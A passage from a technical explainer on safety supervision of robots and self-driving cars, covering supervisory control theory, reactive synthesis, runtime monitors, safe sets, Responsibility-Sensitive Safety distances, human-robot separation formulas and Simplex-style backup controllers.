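The supervisor can disable controllable events, such as "enter the aisle", but not uncontrollable ones, such as "scanner fails". Formally, a supervisor is a function f that takes the sequence of events so far and returns the set of events allowed next, which must always include Σᵤ, the set of all uncontrollable events. The supervisor permits or forbids events but doesn't cause them. Wonham and colleagues say they chose the word "supervisor" for this reason, because a "controller" normally forces its plant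 to act. The theory can also represent forced actions when a designer needs them.

Now let K be the set of sequences the designer accepts, and K̄ the same set together with every beginning of those sequences. A supervisor can allow everything in K̄ and nothing else only if K is controllable:

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

In words, take any acceptable beginning and add any uncontrollable event that could physically come next. The result must be an acceptable beginning too.

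A supervisor could satisfy many safety rules by disabling everything it can, so the theory adds two requirements. The supervised plant must be nonblocking, meaning that from every state it can reach, some continuation completes the task. The supervisor should also forbid as little as possible. If K isn't controllable, the supervisor can enforce only a controllable subset of it. There is always a unique largest such subset, though it may be empty. An algorithm finds it by repeatedly removing the sequences that an uncontrollable event could spoil. If the automata for L and K have m and n states, this takes at most mn rounds.

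### The brake test and the aisle

Suppose the warehouse robot has to deliver one pallet in a narrow aisle. It can be waiting outside, testing its brakes, outside after passing the test, in the aisle, or finished. Only "finished" is marked as a completed task. The controllable events are "start test", "enter" and "deliver". The test result, "pass" or "fail", is uncontrollable, and a failure sends the robot back to waiting. The robot is physically able to enter the aisle without a test.

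Under the first rule, the robot may enter only after passing its brake test. The supervisor enforces this by disabling "enter" while the robot is waiting outside. Neither "pass" nor "fail" can break the rule, so the rule is controllable. The supervised robot is nonblocking, since from every state some sequence of events leads to a delivery. That doesn't guarantee a delivery, because a robot with worn-out brakes could fail the test forever.

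Now add a person, who can be in the aisle or out of it. "Step in" and "step out" are both uncontrollable, and there are 5 × 2 = 10 combined states. A natural second rule is that the robot and the person must never be in the aisle together. The obvious supervisor disables "enter" whenever the person is in the aisle, but this isn't enough. The sequence "start test, pass, enter" is acceptable while the aisle is empty, and "step in" can come next. The algorithm then works as follows:

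1. It removes the forbidden state, with the robot and the person both in the aisle. Nine states remain.
2. It removes the state with the robot alone in the aisle, because one uncontrollable event leads from there to the forbidden state. Eight remain.
3. Every route to a delivery went through the aisle, so the robot can no longer finish from its starting state. The nonblocking requirement eliminates everything that is left.

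The result is empty, so the rule cannot be enforced on a robot that has to make deliveries. A robot can keep the rule only by never entering the aisle.

One solution is to change the plant by adding a lockable gate. This makes "step in" controllable, since the supervisor can lock the gate before the robot enters. Another is to change the rule to "the robot may be in the aisle only in slow mode", which the supervisor can enforce because it selects the mode. The person and the robot may still meet, but at a speed from which the robot stops in 6 cm. The automaton contains no distances and no clock, so the theory doesn't cover whether the robot brakes early enough. Runtime assurance handles this by acting on a boundary in the robot's physical state.

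*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can open and close every door except one, which the cat can always use. It must never let the animals share a room, and must always leave them a way back to where they started. As soon as one animal leaves its starting room, the computed supervisor locks the other one in.

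The method requires much more computation for large systems. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, combined states. Engineers therefore often compute a separate supervisor for each rule and run them together, but supervisors that are nonblocking on their own can block when combined. For example, one supervisor might let the robot enter only when the gate is locked, while another, written for fire safety, lets the gate lock only when a robot is inside. Either supervisor alone allows deliveries, but when both run, the robot stays outside forever.

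### Synthesized supervisors that never finish

Conner and colleagues also compute supervisors automatically, but with a different method called reactive synthesis. It has five steps:

1. An engineer lists the robot's capabilities, such as moving, grabbing and placing, and the outcomes each can report. In the study these were "completed" and "failure".
2. Software turns the list and the task into a specification, which consists of assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees the supervisor must meet. The specification uses GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that keeps the computation manageable.
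3. A solver treats the specification as a game against the surroundings, which choose the outcome of every action. The specification is realizable if some strategy meets the guarantees whenever the surroundings satisfy the assumptions.
4. An auditing program searches the solver's strategy for dead ends, and for loops from which the robot can no longer reach its goal.
5. If the audit finds no fault, the software converts the strategy into a state machine that runs on the robot.

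In one test task, a simulated robot had to bring butter and bread from a kitchen to a dining table. Any action could fail, and no supervisor can guarantee delivery if attempts can keep failing forever. The specification therefore needs to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. The first version of this assumption was too weak because it counted as satisfied whenever no move was under way, and the robot always paused to log a failure before trying again. Every move could fail without violating the assumption, so the solver correctly reported that no strategy existed.

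The natural repair is a "pending" flag, which the supervisor sets when it starts an action and clears only when the action is completed. For moving, the assumption becomes

GF(pending → X completed)

where X means "at the next step" and GF means "again and again, without end". The flag stays set while the robot logs a failure, so the pause no longer satisfies the assumption. With this change the specification became realizable.

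But the supervisor controls the flag. If it stops ordering moves after a failure, no move can be completed and the flag stays set forever. The assumption is then false, so the supervisor no longer has to meet the guarantees, which apply only when the assumptions are true. In one of the resulting strategies, the robot could end up in a loop of three states, trying to place an item and never moving again.

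Conner and colleagues ran this version 44 times, using two ways of encoding the capabilities and 22 orderings of the variables. All 44 specifications were realizable, and every strategy contained this kind of trap. Such traps also appeared when they added doors to the task, and in the corresponding specifications for the quadcopter. Peak memory use gave little warning, since it was within 6% of that for specifications without the defect. Adding a guarantee that the supervisor must keep retrying didn't help, because the false assumption cancelled that guarantee along with the rest.

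In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, a trapped supervisor is "blocking". Their theory requires a route to the goal from every reachable state. GR(1) requires only that the guarantees hold if the assumptions do, so the auditing program in effect adds the requirement that a route to the goal always exists.

Another formulation did better. It doesn't assume eventual success, and the supervisor can satisfy its guarantee either by reaching the goal or by running into failures endlessly, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The study made six comparisons across four domains: a coffee maker and the delivery robot in two versions each, a river-crossing puzzle and the quadcopter. Within the time allowed, only this formulation without the pending flag produced working controllers in all six comparisons under both encodings. For the delivery robot without doors, the simplified strategy had 19 states.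 A clean audit, like the nonblocking property, shows that a route to the goal stays open, but the robot may still never take it.

The team also flew the aircraft more than a dozen times. On several flights, the external tracking system briefly lost the quadcopter's position, and the onboard software abandoned the flight path and reported a failure. In every case the team observed, the supervisor logged the failure, landed the quadcopter and disarmed it. The team presents the flights as qualitative evidence because it didn't systematically record how many succeeded.

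### What three supervisors receive

The supervisor in *Safe-ROS* has only two modes, driving and stopped, and one input, the shortest distance in the robot's lidar (laser scanner) data. If the distance falls below 5 cm, the safety program stores the fact "too close", sends a stop signal, and then stores the fact "stopped". A second program between the navigation software and the wheels normally passes velocity commands through, but replaces them with zero when the stop signal arrives.

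The researchers used a model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a program, to prove that whenever the safety program stores "too close", it eventually stores "stopped". They used another tool to verify a model of the program that replaces the commands. These proofs cover stored facts and messages. The safety program itself stores "stopped" right after sending the signal, so the first property would hold even if the wheels kept turning.

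According to the paper, the model checker can't express explicit timing, so "eventually" has no deadline. This matters a great deal at 5 cm, because a robot with the warehouse robot's brakes can stop within that distance only from √(2 × 2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.45 m/s or less, even if the software reacts instantly.

In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. According to the paper, however, the prototype's safety system shares a lidar and a computer with the navigation software it oversees, and the work provides no guarantee for the system as a whole. If the lidar missed an obstacle, neither the safety system nor the navigation software would be warned.

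Negri's proposed supervisor for warehouse robots receives far more information. Its design comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses to avoid and looks for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context. For a robot that travels at up to 2 m/s among people, the analysis found nine unsafe control actions and led to eight safety requirements.

Many of the scenarios behind these involve no broken part. In one, a site runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the response delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a robot then travels about 32 cm farther before it reacts. In another, a change in lighting lowers the perception software's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off an alarm. In a third, radio interference destroys an emergency-stop command without triggering the watchdog, which can happen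 if heartbeats get through before and after the lost message. The proposed remedy is for the robot to acknowledge every safety command within 10 milliseconds, with up to three retransmissions if it doesn't.

The supervisor has three parts. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, declining accuracy, delays and sensor faults. A predictor estimates the risk a few moments ahead. A decision engine can change the mode, reduce the speed or trigger an emergency stop. The existing design could only continue or stop. The supervisor must command a speed of at most 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds of an unfamiliar input. A robot at full speed could travel 4 m in that time.

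The robot's perception software still has to detect people. Its target is to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, so if each scenario has one hazard, it could miss 1,000 and still pass. Negri describes the framework as proposed and still in development. The 30-day pilot with 10 robots and the six-month trial with 120 have not been scheduled yet, so the claim that the design satisfies all eight requirements is a prediction.

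*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes a finer scale of autonomy, with five "gears" that set which actions an agent may take at a given moment, from observing and suggesting to planning and executing. Above the gears, four governance states (stable, meta, assisted and regulated) set how much autonomy the agent has overall. A robot arm with a growing position error could lose permission to execute movements but continue to observe and make suggestions. The supervisor bases these choices on evidence collected during operation, and a group of robots must also reach consensus on certain actions.

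Ramaswamy and Wang tested the scheme on a simulated assembly cell with three robot arms, using fault sizes from real measurements of how arms lose accuracy. Over 10,000 simulated episodes it detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline. Because the baseline is so weak, the comparison is little help in judging how the scheme would fare against a good monitor on each arm. They also prove that the robots never collide, but only under their stated assumptions.

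### When the reports are wrong

Suppose the warehouse robot passes its brake test at 8:00, and at 8:10 a brake line develops a leak that no sensor detects. At 8:15 the supervisor has received only "start test, pass", the same events it would have received if the brakes were fine, so it must allow "enter" in both cases or in neither. If it allows "enter", the robot can drive into the aisle with failing brakes. The only alternative is to stop all deliveries, even when the brakes work.

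Supervisory control theory has a condition for this, called observability. Whenever two histories look the same to the supervisor, an event acceptable after one must not be forbidden after the other. Wonham and colleagues explain that a supervisor with incomplete information can achieve exactly the behaviour a controllable specification describes only if the specification is also observable. If it isn't observable, there may be no single best compromise, whereas a specification that isn't controllable always has one. Testing the brakes before every aisle would shorten the time a leak goes unnoticed. A pressure sensor would shorten it further, but the supervisor would then depend on the sensor.

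A capability can also report a false outcome. Conner and colleagues note that synthesis guarantees the right response to whichever outcome a capability reports, but the accuracy of the report depends on the capability itself. If a faulty brake test reports "pass", a supervisor proven to meet its specification will follow it and allow a robot that can't stop to enter the aisle.

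## Safety envelopes and their limits

Even in the correct mode, the warehouse robot can be unsafe, because normal mode allows speeds up to 2 m/s, which is fine 3 m from a wall but too fast 50 cm from it. Engineers can define the safety envelope as all the states that break no limit now, or as the smaller set of states from which the robot can also avoid breaking one later.

### Breaking no limit and being safe

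Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet (0.61 m) from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The only limit is that the car must not hit the wall, and so far it hasn't. But it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds. To stop in time, it would have to brake at v²/(2d) ≈ 1,600 m/s², or more than 160 g, and few cars can brake much harder than 1 g.

This car is in the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment. If engineers write each limit as a function φᵢ(x) that is zero or positive when the state x respects it, the constraint set is

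C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 m apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30 m. An aircraft 31 m from its leader is in the constraint set even if it is closing too fast to turn away in time.

The safe set leaves out such hopeless cases. It contains only the states from which the machine can keep within the limits for all future time. Control theorists define it in terms of sets that a machine never leaves. A set S is forward invariant under a particular controller if a machine that starts in S stays there while that controller is in charge:

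x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

A set of states is control invariant if at least one controller can make it forward invariant using only commands the machine can carry out. One example is the set of states from which the warehouse robot can still stop before a wall. Under a planner that always accelerates, the robot would soon leave this set, so the set isn't forward invariant under that planner. It is still control invariant because a controller that brakes in time would keep the robot inside.

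The viability kernel is the largest control invariant set within the constraint set. From any state outside it, no controller can prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" for any forward invariant part of the constraint set, so one machine can have many safe sets, the largest it can achieve being the viability kernel.

### Deriving a safe set

Hobbs and colleagues work out the viability kernel for a vehicle moving in a straight line towards an obstacle. The obstacle is at position 0 and the vehicle's position x₁ is negative during the approach, so the distance between them is −x₁. The vehicle's speed towards the obstacle is x₂, and its acceleration u can range from −1 to 1 m/s². The only safety constraint is −x₁ ≥ 0.

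1. The vehicle's best chance of avoiding a crash is full braking, u = −1.
2. From speed x₂, full braking takes x₂ seconds and covers x₂²/2 metres.
3. The vehicle stops in time if this is no more than the distance available, so x₂²/2 ≤ −x₁.
4. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0.

If the vehicle is standing still or moving away, it only has to be on the correct side of the obstacle, and h(x) = −x₁.

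At 8 m from the obstacle and 3 m/s, h = 16 − 9 = 7, so the vehicle is safe. At the same distance and 5 m/s, h = 16 − 25 = −9. The vehicle is still in the constraint set, but it will hit the obstacle at √9 = 3 m/s even with full braking.

By Nagumo's theorem, under some smoothness conditions, the set where h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point where h = 0. For the approaching vehicle, h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u). Full braking makes this rate zero, so a vehicle that starts braking on the boundary follows it to a standstill, just touching the obstacle. With any weaker braking on the boundary, h falls below zero and a crash becomes inevitable. Inside the boundary, the controller can issue any command for a while, but on the boundary only full braking is safe. Real designs add a margin so that the vehicle stops short of the obstacle.

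This derivation is short because the vehicle has only two state variables and an obvious best action. For more complicated machines, engineers often settle for a smaller set that they can prove invariant. Another example from Hobbs and colleagues is a weight on a damped spring, whose position and speed must each stay between −1 and 1. The constraint set is a square, and the invariant set they find is an ellipse covering about 69% of it. Some states outside the ellipse are also safe, so a safeguard that used this set would sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

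The time needed to compute the exact set also grows quickly with the size of the problem. Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, studied a robot that has to revisit two areas before its information about either becomes too uncertain. Computing one invariant set for the whole problem took 3,319 seconds on a laptop, while computing a separate set for each area took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds. They proved that checking both small sets is equivalent to checking the large one if the uncertainty in each area changes independently of the other. This shortcut doesn't work when the parts affect each other, as two cars in the same lane do.

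### The robot's stopping rule

The stopping distance calculated for the watchdog becomes a driving rule when the robot's normal reaction time t replaces the timeout. With speed v and braking deceleration b, the robot's distance d to an obstacle must satisfy

d ≥ vt + v²/(2b)

The reaction time runs from the moment the obstacle becomes visible until the brakes act. If it is 0.15 s, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.3 m before braking and 1 m while braking, so it needs 1.3 m to stop. The 1 m envelope at the start left out the reaction time, so it was too short even for a dry floor. If an obstacle became visible 1 m away, the robot would hit it at about 1.1 m/s.

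The rule depends on the control loop running on time. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses a theorem prover to verify such rules, and the proofs need an upper limit on the reaction delay. Without one, the robot would not be safe, because its controller might never run. If the warehouse robot's planner stops running, the relevant delay is the watchdog's timeout.

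The rule also assumes that the obstacle stays still. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance* calls this guarantee static safety. Its next guarantee, passive safety, covers moving obstacles. The robot must never touch anything while it is moving, so it has to stop before the obstacle can reach it. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. If the robot takes 0.15 s to react and 1 s to brake, the person covers 1.84 m in that time. Adding the distance the robot itself travels while stopping, it has to start reacting when the person is about 3.1 m away. This works only if engineers know the obstacle's maximum speed.

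Passive safety still allows a forklift to run into a robot that has stopped. Under passive friendly safety, the robot must also leave the forklift enough room to brake. A forklift at 3 m/s, with a driver who reacts within 1 s and brakes at 3 m/s², needs 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 m to stop. This stronger guarantee therefore also depends on assumptions about the driver's slowest reaction and the forklift's weakest braking.

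### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a public road, no set of assumptions covers everything other drivers could do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a motorway with other cars on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the car has no room to escape, and the only way to rule out this situation is to keep the car off the road.

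The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the more modest goal that a self-driving car should never cause an accident and should be able to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal "duty of care" into formulas meant to ensure this. They preferred this to proving safety by test driving, because showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and a change to the planning software would mean starting again.

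RSS has five rules, which cover following, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others cause. For following another car, it requires a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max.

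Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | The rear car's travel at its current speed during the response time | 10 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel if it is accelerating when the front car brakes | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) | Its braking distance from the 21 m/s it has now reached | 55.1 m |
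| −v_f²/(2b_max) | The distance the front car covers while it brakes | −25 m |

The total is about 40.4 m, or roughly a two-second gap. In this example, an extra 0.1 s of response time adds 3.2 m. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle, where network delays can lengthen the response.

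RSS also specifies a "proper response". When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may keep accelerating, at no more than a, for at most the response time. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents rear-end collisions. The car starts with a safe gap, and each dangerous episode ends without a crash, either with a safe gap or at a standstill. If every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

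A car can also calculate its response to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest result. This keeps the computation small in heavy traffic. The method works only because the rules never require a car to speed up for one vehicle and brake for another.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof that the rule for distances along the lane is safe and optimal. But the original proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than b_min. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. In the example above, if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car would come to rest well behind the front car. But during its response time the rear car speeds up to 21 m/s while the front car slows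 to 18 m/s. The rear car gains about 1.9 m before the speeds match, so with a smaller gap the cars collide while both are still braking. The paper adds a term for this case.

### Where IEEE 2846 stands

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulation should set the parameters of RSS, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. The industry has so far only partly achieved this. IEEE Standard 2846 (2022) lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must take into account in their safety models.

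The standard is still active. An amendment, 2846a, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, describes how to find values for the assumptions. The working group scheduled a workshop for July 2026 to collect proposals for new projects, but IEEE's page for the standard lists no active projects. The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but not Mobileye.

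IEEE's *WG* page places errors in perception and prediction outside the standard's scope and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, point out that the standard doesn't prescribe a conformity test or specify how the self-driving car itself should behave. It therefore can't guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe together.

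Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a plane that must all lie within a distance δ of each other. Two points can each be within δ of a reference point but up to 2δ apart if they are on opposite sides of it. Something similar can happen on the road. Suppose one company's cars follow at 40.4 m because the company assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², and another company's cars can brake at 10 m/s². Each design may be reasonable on its own, but if the car in front brakes at its limit, it stops after 20 m instead of 25 m, and in the worst case the car behind hits it at 6.3 m/s.

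### Separation between people and robot arms

Factories have a similar problem at shorter range. A robot arm that works near people often uses speed and separation monitoring, which slows the arm as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, with a laser scanner that supervises a protective field and a larger warning field around it. If the person is at distance d, the fields end at d₀ and d₁, and d lies between them, the arm moves at its normal speed multiplied by

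s(d) = (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀)

The arm runs at full speed when the warning field is empty and stops when someone enters the protective field. If the protective field extends to 0.35 m and the warning field to 1.35 m, the arm slows to half speed when a person is 0.85 m away.

The protective distance adds up several things that can happen before the arm stops. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates it for a small arm as

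S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person moves at v_h while the arm reacts for time T_r and then stops in time T_s. With the study's values of 0.8 m/s, 0.08 s and 0.15 s, the person covers 18 cm. The arm moves at v_r = 0.3 m/s during its reaction time, which adds 2 cm, and its stopping distance S_s adds another 2 cm if it slows evenly. C, the distance a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, is 8 cm. The margins Z_d and Z_r, for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm, add 2 cm each. The total is about 35 cm. More than half of this is the person's movement, so doubling their assumed speed to 1.6 m/s would raise the total to 53 cm.

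According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), these formulas have moved from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, to a binding annex of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots.

### A machine-checked separation monitor

*LeanSafeHRC*, the monitor Rashid published in November 2026, grades its responses in a similar way. Its configuration has four numbers: a warning distance, a stop distance, a maximum robot speed and a maximum contact force. The monitor first sets a risk level based on the distance to the person, then raises that level if another limit requires it.

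| Assessed risk | What leads to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No person near, speed and force within limits | Continue |
| Warning | A person within the warning distance, or the robot moving too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | A person within the stop distance, or too much contact force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | An emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main theorems about this logic: the monitor's response is always one that the policy permits for the assessed risk, it is always the mildest such response, and the robot continues unrestricted only if the monitor has assessed the risk as safe. Rashid also ran seven scenarios covering all four levels, and the monitor responded as intended in each.

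The proofs apply to the program that runs, since they are about the monitor's own Lean code. This prevents the common mistakes engineers make when they translate a verified model into software. But the theorems hold for every configuration, including one with a stop distance of 1 cm, so they don't show that a chosen stop distance is safe. They also take the measured distance as given. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or a live sensor.

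The monitor's risk levels can also fail to match the safe set, even when all three theorems hold. Suppose an engineer gives the warehouse robot a stop distance of 1.3 m, a warning distance of 2 m and a top speed of 2 m/s. A fault then lets the robot reach 3 m/s when it is 2.1 m from a person who is standing still. The person is outside the warning distance but the robot is too fast, so the monitor assesses the risk as "warning" and commands a lower speed. By the stopping rule, the robot needs 0.45 + 2.25 = 2.7 m to stop. It has already left the safe set, and even full braking would end in a collision at about 1.5 m/s.

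The monitor also evaluates each moment separately, so it responds the same way to a person 1 m away whether they are approaching or leaving. A larger stop distance would compensate for this but cause more stops.

### Who sets the numbers, and what caution costs

For road vehicles, developers mostly choose the parameters, with guidance from the IEEE. In a factory, a standard may supply the formula, but somebody still has to choose how fast to assume people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses 0.8 m/s, based on the size of the workspace.

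Measurements can help set a safety envelope. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* tracks people in a robot cell with cameras, maps where they spend their time and proposes new safety settings. It compares these with the old settings on cost, cycle time and use of space. But the map shows where people usually stand, which is weak evidence about where someone might run when a colleague shouts for help. Averages have a similar weakness on the road, where *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies of real traffic in which parameters that matched average human driving were sometimes not cautious enough for bad conditions and not efficient enough for good ones.

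More cautious values lengthen the gap between cars, which reduces how many cars a lane can carry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which b_max is infinite and the rear car treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example at 20 m/s, the gap grows from 40.4 m to 65.4 m. If each car is 5 m long, the number of cars that can pass in one lane falls from about 1,590 an hour to 1,020.

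The rear car's braking matters even more. If engineers could guarantee that it brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4, while still assuming 8 m/s² for the front car, the gap would shrink from 40.4 m to 12.8 m. They can't safely assume the higher figure if brakes wear or overheat. On ice, the gap becomes much longer. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for two cars at 25 m/s with a range of braking abilities, and the results ran from 1.4 m to 727 m. A car that always kept a 727 m gap would be of little use on a dry road.

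Caution also slows work in factories. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) say that standard separation monitoring causes unnecessary halts because it assumes a person keeps moving at constant velocity. A robot arm can therefore stop for someone who is reaching towards it but already slowing down. The paper's method uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the two will get. The arm then stops less often, but its safety also depends on the acceleration measurement.

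### When reasonable assumptions fail

RSS protects a car only while its assumptions hold, and Koopman and colleagues list several ways they could fail. A boulder could fall onto the road and stop the front car far more abruptly than its brakes could. The front car could swerve and reveal a much slower one, or another car could cut in too close. The rear car's brakes could fade during an emergency stop.

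In the example at 20 m/s, if the front car hits a boulder and stops at once, the rear car has 40.4 m to stop but needs 65.4 m. In the worst case, it hits the front car at about 14 m/s (50 km/h), even though it has done nothing wrong under RSS.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. They reply that neither people nor machines can drive without some assumptions about others. This is convincing for the car in the next lane, because no practical gap protects against a car that swerves without warning. It is less convincing for the car in front, where a larger gap does help, though it lets fewer cars through per hour. Some assumption is necessary, but the choice of 8 m/s² still needs its own justification.

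Koopman and colleagues propose replacing the single set of assumptions with many. They divide a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed and validated it for, into small regions called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry roads and another icy hills. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case within each region, and the car switches between regions as its estimate of the conditions changes. Outside all of them, it falls back on defensive behaviour such as stopping. A supervisory controller would do this switching, selecting an envelope along with the mode.

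This makes cautious values practical, since a car needs to keep the icy-hill distance only where there might be ice. The uncertainty is then about which region applies. In their calculations for 25 m/s, a car that can brake at 0.6 to 1 g, behind one that can brake at 0.7 to 1 g, needs a gap of 40.5 m. If its brakes have overheated and it can brake at only 0.3 to 0.4 g, it needs 100.1 m. Until the car detects the change, it will keep a gap about 60 m too short, relying on a proof that is valid only for the region it has left.

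## Runtime assurance that switches to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture enforces a safe distance by taking control from the primary controller and giving it to a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. On the warehouse robot, the primary controller is the learned planner, and the backup could be a short program that only brakes. On every cycle, a decision module checks the state estimate and the planner's command against a switching condition, then connects one of the two controllers to the motors. A return rule determines when the planner gets control back.

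In the original design, engineers have to verify the backup and the decision module but not the planner, so they can retrain the planner every week without repeating the safety proof. The backup is easier to verify than the planner because it doesn't have to deliver pallets, but it must work from every state in which it might take over.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on safely upgrading control software while it runs. In 2001, Lui Sha described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called it "run time assurance" in 2013. In 2015, Schierman and colleagues extended the approach to several layers of an aircraft's software, from the inner control loop up to mission planning for a fleet.

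### One step too late

In an explicit check, engineers compute the safe set before the machine ever runs. For the vehicle approaching an obstacle, this set contains the states where h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² is zero or positive. If the decision module waited until h was negative, no braking could prevent the crash, so it has to switch earlier:

use the backup controller if h(x) < ε, and the primary controller otherwise

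Here ε is a positive buffer. Hobbs and colleagues print this inequality, and its counterpart for simulated manoeuvres, the other way round. As printed, theirs would put the backup in control deep inside the safe set and the primary controller in control at the edge, which contradicts their explanation.

The right buffer size depends on how far the vehicle can travel between two checks. Suppose the decision module runs every 0.5 s and the primary controller always commands full acceleration, 1 m/s². In one period, a vehicle at speed v travels 0.5v + 0.125 metres and gains 0.5 m/s.

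| Time | Position | Speed | h | Checking only the present state, with no buffer | Checking the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −5 m | 2 m/s | 6 | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| 0.5 s | −3.875 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.5 | Accelerate | Brake |
| 1 s | −2.5 m | 3 m/s | −4 | Brake, too late | Does not occur |

At 0.5 s the vehicle is still in the safe set, so a monitor that checks only the present state lets it accelerate. At the next check h is −4, and the monitor switches to full braking one step too late to prevent the vehicle from hitting the obstacle at √4 = 2 m/s.

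Hobbs and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that tests the next state instead:

1. Predict the state that the proposed command would produce one period from now.
2. If that state is in the safe set, pass the command.
3. Otherwise, send the backup controller's command.

In the example, this check predicts h = −4 at 0.5 s, so the vehicle brakes immediately. Full braking keeps h at 1.5, and the vehicle stops 0.75 m from the obstacle. The general case follows by induction. If the machine is in the safe set now, a command that passes the check keeps it there for another period. The backup's command does too, because the set is invariant under the backup controller. The argument holds only if the machine starts in the safe set and the model predicts its motion correctly.

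A check of the present state can also work if its buffer is large enough. Full acceleration lowers h by 2v + 0.5 in one period, or 6.5 at 3 m/s. With a fixed buffer of 6.5, the vehicle would brake at the start, where h is 6, and stop 3 m from the obstacle instead of 0.75 m. Checking more often also helps, because a period of 0.05 s shrinks the drop at 2.5 m/s from 5.5 to about 0.5.

### Simulating the way out

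An implicit check doesn't need a formula for the safe set. The decision module predicts the next state, then simulates the backup controller taking over from that state. It passes the primary controller's command only if every simulated state respects the limits and the last one lies in a backup set, a set of states in which engineers know the machine can stay safely. For a ground robot, the backup set could be standing still. An aeroplane can't stop in midair, so it might circle until someone decides what to do next, and a spacecraft might use a safe orbit.

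For the vehicle at 0.5 s, the simulation starts from the predicted position of −2.5 m and speed of 3 m/s. The vehicle needs 3²/2 = 4.5 m to stop and has only 2.5 m, so the decision module rejects the command. Checking the command with h leads to the same decision, but requires deriving h first.

Simulating one manoeuvre takes fairly little computation, which matters for machines with so many state variables that computing the whole safe set may be impractical. Simulation also makes changes easier to handle. If a heavy pallet lengthens the warehouse robot's braking distance, the software only has to change a parameter in the simulation.

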